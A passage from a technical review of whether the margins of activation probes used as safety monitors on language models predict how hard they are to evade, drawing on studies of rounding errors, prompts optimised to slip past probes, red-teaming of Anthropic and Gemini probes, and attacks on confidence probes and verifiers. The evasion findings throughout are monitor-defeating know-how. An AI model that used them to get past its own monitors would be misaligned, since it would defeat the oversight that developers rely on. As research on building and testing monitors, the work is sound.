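Small changes at several layers can add up. Leaving the scaling aside, suppose the gap between the top two scores is 5, and that it falls by 4 for each unit of change at an early layer and by 3 for each unit at a later one. Closing the gap takes 1.25 units at the early layer alone, or about 1.67 at the later layer alone. Changing the early layer by 0.8 and the later one by 0.6 also closes it, since 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, but the total change is only √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.

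The perturbations allowed in a monitor's all-layer margin include changing only the activation that the probe reads. The all-layer margin is therefore at most the probe's margin divided by the length of the previous layer's output. With a probe margin of 6 and a previous output of length 100, it is at most 0.06. It is even lower if the layers before the probe amplify small changes, an effect that the probe's margin doesn't measure.

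Wei and Ma introduced this margin to study accuracy on new data. Earlier bounds for deep networks often grew exponentially with the number of layers. Wei and Ma proved that if a network classifies all *n* training examples correctly, its error rate on new examples is, up to a constant and a small extra term, at most

(*C*/√*n*) · √(average of 1/*m*²) · log² *n*

where *m* is an example's all-layer margin and *C* adds up the complexities of the layers. They extended the result to altered inputs by using the worst case within the neighbourhood of each training example. A training method that encourages larger all-layer margins also improved accuracy on both ordinary and altered images.

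These bounds concern average error, so they don't show that the all-layer margin ranks inputs by robustness. The margin is also hard to compute because it requires a search over changes at every layer, and a search that misses the smallest combination of changes that causes an error overestimates the margin. For a language model, many of those combinations would not correspond to any possible prompt.

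### What changes with language models

A probe on a language model resembles the last layer of an image classifier, but the conditions of the 2024 test don't carry over well. Pixels can change almost continuously, whereas the smallest edit to a prompt replaces, adds or removes a token. An input margin counted in edits is a whole number, so many prompts would have the same margin. The explanation based on preserving distances is also less plausible, because a single typing error can rotate the activation at the altered token by about 50 degrees.

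Ngnawé and colleagues' 2024 test used only networks trained to resist small changes to images, because in an ordinary network almost every image is close to the boundary, leaving little to rank. Developers usually add probes to language models whose activations have had no comparable training. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such training can matter. Its detectors flag an image as altered when its logit margin is small relative to an estimate of how fast the margin can change. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one detector wrongly flagged 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of altered images.

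That method also relies on a limit to the size of the change. An image that can move only a short distance can't land far past the boundary, so if it crosses, its new margin must be small. Someone rewording a prompt has no such limit, so the new activation may fall far below the monitor's threshold.

Linear classifiers on frozen language encoders are closer to activation monitors than image classifiers are. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* compared two such encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Their accuracy was the same to two decimal places, but the same search in embedding space changed the decision on 19 percentage points more of the reviews for one encoder than for the other. The search allowed the same distance for both encoders, so a difference in the scale of their embeddings could explain some of the gap. Whether a change ended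 near real examples of the other class depended on both the distance to the boundary and how close those examples were to the starting point. The search moved the embeddings directly, so these results don't show how far a change of wording would move them.

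## What tests on language model monitors show

A language model can compute slightly different activations for the same prompt from one run to the next. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the batch size (the number of prompts the model processes together). The result also depends on the number format. Nobody chooses these errors to evade the monitor, so they are a much milder test of its margins than a search for evasive prompts.

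### Rounding errors rarely change a verdict

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured both kinds of error in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri trained 768 probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, or spam from ordinary text messages. A third of the probes used logistic regression and the rest were small neural networks. Each probe learned from activations computed with one batch size and number format, then classified test activations computed with others.

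At the last token of the prompt, changing the batch size or format never moved a probe's accuracy by more than 0.47 percentage points. A new mistake on one input can cancel a correction on another and leave accuracy unchanged, so Khatri also compared individual verdicts, using the final-layer probes trained on activations in a precise 32-bit format. Of these verdicts, 0.076% changed.

In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, changing the batch size shifted Llama's activations by about 1.3% of their length. Such a shift can change a linear probe's classification only if it is larger than the margin. Khatri infers that the inputs whose classifications changed were within rounding distance of the boundary, but doesn't report their margins.

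Comparing bfloat16 with float16, another 16-bit format, supports the inference. Errors in float16 were about an eighth as large, so they should change an eighth as many verdicts if inputs are spread evenly through the narrow region around the boundary. When only the batch size differed, 0.143% of verdicts changed in bfloat16 and 0.018% in float16, a ratio of about eight. Only the bfloat16 figure includes Gemma, because its activations overflow float16. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

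The same errors changed the language model's choice of next token far more often than they changed a probe's verdict. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the chosen token for 2.1% of inputs, about 15 times the rate for probe verdicts. Khatri attributes the difference to margins. The model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, and the top two often have almost equal scores, while most activations lie well away from a probe's boundary.

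Rounding errors are a favourable test of the margin because they disturb every input similarly. An activation's length and the number of tokens in the input together explained only about 5% of the variation in the relative size of the error. If all activations shift by about the same amount, those that cross the boundary must be among the ones that started closest to it.

The errors also have no consistent direction. In all 224 comparisons in the 16-bit formats, activations moved about as far between batch sizes of 4 and 16 as between 4 and 8 or between 8 and 16, as they would if each batch size produced its own independent errors. If larger batches pushed activations steadily one way, the distance from 4 to 16 would equal the other two combined. A move of 1% of an activation's length in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions typically changes its signed distance to the boundary by only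 about 0.016% of that length. The errors may change it by more, because they tended to be largest in the directions in which the data vary most, and a probe may rely on some of those.

These conditions no longer held once the text changed. When a model generates a reply, a rounding error can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ. In bfloat16, two runs with different batch sizes had different 20th tokens in 25% of cases. Across all the comparisons, probes reading the activation at that token changed their verdict in 12.9% of cases where the replies had diverged, and in 0.15% where every token checked was the same. Among diverged replies, the rate was between 12.5% and 15.8% for every change of format or batch size, so the size of the original error made little difference.

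That rate is close to the one for David and colleagues' probe, where typing errors pushed one in eight flagged prompts below the threshold, although the tasks were different. Khatri expects rounding errors to affect safety probes more than they affected these probes, because safety probes work at low false positive rates on harder inputs and so have smaller margins.

### Optimised prompts moved further than the margin

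Optimising prompts to evade a probe produced much larger shifts in its score. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards, two of them linear probes, on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model with weak safety training. The probe at a middle layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. It blocked none of 300 prompts optimised to evade it, which scored 66.4 points lower on average than the plain versions.

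The study doesn't give the average score of the plain prompts, but its other figures limit it. The highest-scoring optimised prompt scored −10.5, so the average for optimised prompts was at most −10.5 and the average for plain ones was at most −10.5 + 66.4 = 55.9. The threshold was −5.2. The average plain prompt was therefore at most 55.9 + 5.2 = 61.1 points above it, which gives

average fall / average clean margin ≥ 66.4 / 61.1 ≈ 1.09

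Dividing both numbers by ‖*w*‖ would turn them into distances without changing the ratio, so we don't need the probe's weights. The true ratio is higher unless every optimised prompt scored exactly −10.5. The average also includes the 11 plain prompts that the probe missed, which have negative margins.

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the monitor's threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but at that threshold it flagged 26% of the harmless prompts from the same benchmark as the harmful ones. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but made the margins even smaller.

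Every optimised prompt evaded the probe, so the result can't show whether prompts with larger margins were harder to turn into evasions. Testing that would require the number of attempts each prompt took. The result does show that a probe can have a high AUROC and a high block rate on plain prompts and still have margins too small to prevent evasion for any prompt tested.

The other probe, at an early layer, was much less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.643. It blocked 21 of the plain prompts and none of the optimised ones, which scored 24.6 points lower on average. Scores from different probes aren't on a common scale, and both probes missed every optimised prompt at this budget, so the smaller fall doesn't mean that this probe was harder to evade.

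Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how well each probe told apart two collections of harmless prompts. The early-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.866, higher than its AUROC for detecting harm, and the middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.792. The probes were therefore responding partly to the kind of text, and a harmful prompt could have a large margin only because it resembled the harmful training set in topic or style. Changing the topic or style might remove that margin without removing the harmful purpose.

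On Llama-2, which has stronger safety training, the middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 optimised prompts, meaning the search found no evasion for them within its budget. Comparing the clean margins of those 48 prompts with those of the other 52 would directly test whether margins rank prompts by difficulty, but the study doesn't report those margins.

Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. When the researchers ran the search on Llama-2 with no safeguard, only one of the same 48 requests drew a harmful answer, so the search may have failed because of the model's refusals and not because of the probe. In another test, the probe blocked 514 of 800 optimised prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed to draw a harmful answer without it.

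### Repeated searches disagree about which prompts are hard

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search three times on Vicuna with no safeguard and recorded which of the 100 requests got a harmful answer. They compared the runs using a correlation that is 1 when two runs succeed on exactly the same requests and 0 when their successes are unrelated. The correlations for the three pairs of runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. At a success rate of 74%, a correlation of 0.62 means that two runs have different outcomes on about 15 of the 100 requests.

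The difficulty measured in a single run is partly due to chance, which limits how strongly any predictor can correlate with it. If each run reflects a stable difficulty for each request plus independent chance, the correlation between runs (0.62) is the share of the variation that comes from stable difficulty. Even a perfect predictor of stable difficulty would then correlate at only √0.62 ≈ 0.79 with the results of one run. Averaging three runs raises the stable share to about 0.83 and the limit to 0.91. A margin that correlated at 0.6 with the results of one run would correlate at about 0.76 with stable difficulty.

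Most of the disagreement came from the search. When the researchers split repeated judgements of the same answers into two sets, the sets had an average correlation of 0.93. On Llama-2, where only about 15% of requests succeeded, the three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, so a study with only two runs could have reported any of these values.

With the middle-layer probe on Vicuna, the agreement was almost the same, at 0.63. Every optimised prompt got past the probe, so requests differed in success only because of whether the model gave a harmful answer. A statistical model fitted to the results for all the safeguards attributed 69% of the variation in success to the request, a figure that doesn't depend on which safeguard was present.

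The language model's own refusals can confound tests of the margin. Blatantly harmful requests may have large margins and also be the ones the model refuses most consistently. The margin would then correlate with attack failure even if the probe contributed nothing. A fair test has to compare each prompt's result with the result of the same search with the monitor switched off.

### Design choices in production probes

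Anthropic and Google have published the most detailed results on probes built for deployment. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Red-teamers found one such strategy, which took 30 hours to discover, in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. An earlier system without a probe had 13 in about 695,000 attempts.

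The final system's rate is about a quarter of the earlier one's, but it rests on a single discovery, which is little evidence. If vulnerabilities turned up independently at the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. An adversary also had to deal with both the probe and the classifier, so the count doesn't show how hard the probe alone was to evade.

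Evidence about the probe alone comes from a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges collected from red-teamers. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 failed to stop about 1.4% of the attacks in this set, and probes on fewer layers did worse. Averaging scores over neighbouring tokens and concentrating training on the most suspicious tokens each helped, and doing both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens was better than much shorter or longer ones. Using more than about a quarter of the training data made no difference. Cunningham and colleagues made the comparisons fair in one respect by setting every threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public dataset. However, nobody adapted the exchanges to the probes.

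Kramár and colleagues tested Google's Gemini probes on existing jailbreaks and on attack prompts rewritten to hide their purpose. A separate model checked that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful responses. The next table gives results for five of the probes. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and the selected probe takes the highest attention-weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

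| Probe | Existing jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 70.5% | 47.6% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 3.0% | 14.2% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 2.4% | 43.4% | 87.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 4.9% |
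| Selected probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 3.0% | 11.5% |

Pooling, the way a probe combines scores from many tokens, greatly affected the share of jailbreaks missed. With two linear probes trained in the same way, replacing the average with the highest running average cut the share of existing jailbreaks missed from 70.5% to 3.0%. It also made the probe flag three-quarters of harmless conversations about security, so some of the apparent robustness came from flagging more conversations of every kind.

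Adding a kind of prompt to the training data helped most on prompts of that kind. Including long prompts reduced the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost, but reduced its misses on rewritten attacks much less. The selected probe was far better than the averaging linear probe on existing jailbreaks and long prompts, but only about five points better on rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model reading the full text, missed 20.7% of the rewritten prompts.

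All the probes faced the same rewritten prompts, so these results are weak evidence of what a search aimed at one particular probe would find. They can still be used to rank the 13 probes the paper gives results for, which make 78 pairs. In 56 pairs, the probe that missed fewer plain attacks also missed fewer rewritten ones. In 20 pairs it missed more, and two pairs were tied, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.46. Misses on existing jailbreaks were a worse predictor of how the probes ranked on rewritten attacks, with a tau of 0.26, which could easily arise by chance with so few probes.

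A margin would have to score above 0.46 on this test to be more informative than recall on plain attacks. Part of that agreement comes from the thresholds, since a probe that flags more of everything misses fewer attacks of both kinds. A margin measured from the same thresholds would share this advantage.

Neither paper reports margins in its main text, and many of these designs would be hard to compare by margin. Joining the activations from all layers produces a longer vector, so a probe's margin can grow without evasion becoming harder. The attention probes lack a flat boundary in the original activations, so the distance formula doesn't apply to them.

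Comparing probes of one design trained from different random starting points avoids most of these problems. Choosing the probe with the lowest validation error instead of a typical one reduced the test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points, while changing from the averaging linear probe to the best design reduced it by 3.9 points. But Kramár and colleagues found that the probe that did best on the test set was often much better than the one they had chosen. A better selection method would therefore be useful, and margins could easily be tested as one.

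### Probes trained to resist an attack

If ordinary training leaves probes vulnerable to attack, a developer could train them on attacked inputs. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, using models that answer questions about images. Their probes were small neural networks that used the model's activations to estimate whether its answer was correct. AUROC here is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one.

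Without special training, the probes and other confidence measures had typical AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.83 across the twelve combinations of four models and three benchmarks. Small changes to the images that did not affect the answers lowered the typical AUROC to 0.09 or less in every combination, so wrong answers nearly always received more confidence than correct ones.

The researchers then trained new probes to give stable scores under the attack, with four weights on stability. Before starting, they defined success as an AUROC above 0.55 under the attack and, without the attack, an AUROC above what the wording of the answers alone would give. No probe met both conditions in any of the twelve settings.

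Most probes became more robust by losing information. For Gemma-3-12B on POPE, a benchmark with yes-or-no answers, the probe with the least emphasis on stability had a clean AUROC of 0.865 and an attacked AUROC of 0.061. The most robust probe raised the attacked AUROC to 0.385, still worse than guessing, but its clean AUROC fell to 0.629.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B came closest to being an exception on the same benchmark. Across three training runs, its best probe averaged 0.755 on clean images and 0.536 under attack. The score under attack was slightly better than guessing but below the target. It varied by only about 0.008 between runs, so the shortfall probably wasn't due to chance.

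These probes were trained on activations from a fixed model, so they can become more stable only by relying less on the directions that the attack can move. In the two-axis example, a probe could do this without losing accuracy, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues found no equivalent in their experiments on these models. They didn't try retraining the models, which could change how far the activations move.

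The exceptions were clearer when answers ran to dozens of tokens. Ordinary probes, with no training against the attack, kept an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.62 on two of the four models but fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 on the other two. Model size, architecture, natural answer length and the strength of the signal that the probes read didn't predict which group a model belonged to. The groups differed in how far the attack could move the scores (the reachable shift), which the researchers could measure only by running the attack.

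These probes failed against attacks that changed images, which an adversary can adjust far more finely than text, so training a text monitor against attacks might still work.

### When distance from the boundary did predict resistance

Another part of the same paper shows the clearest relation in these studies between starting distance and resistance. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a second vision-language model as a verifier to judge whether the first model's answer was correct. They gave the adversary a fixed number of queries and showed it only the verifier's decisions. Across twelve pairs of models, the adversary could reverse about half of the decisions.

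For the pair with the strongest verifier, the decisions that changed had started at an average distance of 0.047 from the boundary, compared with 0.335 for those that held. These distances are in the verifier's output score, so they aren't margins in activation space, but they were available before the attack began. The search took a median of 132 queries to first reverse a decision for this pair, compared with 52 to 63 for weaker verifiers.

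Comparing verifiers gives weaker evidence than comparing decisions within one verifier. The verifiers that held up best were also the most accurate on unaltered images, so their ordinary AUROC might have predicted the result just as well. That explanation doesn't apply to decisions within one verifier, where the pattern resembles the agreement between logit and input margins in margin-consistent image classifiers.

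The protection also depended on how much the adversary knew. Among the nine pairs where the researchers could compute exact gradients through the verifier, the verifier's average AUROC was 0.69 on clean images, and an adversary with those gradients reduced it to 0.22. Starting distance identified which decisions a limited search would fail to reverse, but it didn't make the verifier robust against a stronger search.

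*One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) also links reversed guardrail decisions to small margins on clean inputs, but it defines margin as the output probability's distance from 0.5, not as distance from a probe's decision boundary in activation space.

### Which predictions the studies test

None of these studies measures the margins of several probes and compares them with the effort needed to evade each one. The Gemini results come closest to testing whether probes with larger margins are harder to evade, because many probes were tested on the same prompts, but they include only error rates. The table shows which predictions each set of results bears on.

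| Evidence | Distances reported | Prediction it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding errors | None for individual inputs | Ranking inputs under one probe, without an adversary |
| Optimised prompts on Vicuna | Enough to limit the average margin | Whether the average margin exceeds the shift, but no ranking |
| Anthropic's probes | None | Ranking probe designs, using fixed attacks |
| Gemini probes | None in the main text | Ranking probes, using error rates |
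| Probes trained against an attack | None | Ranking probes by training method |
| Separate verifier | Distances in output score | Ranking decisions under one verifier |
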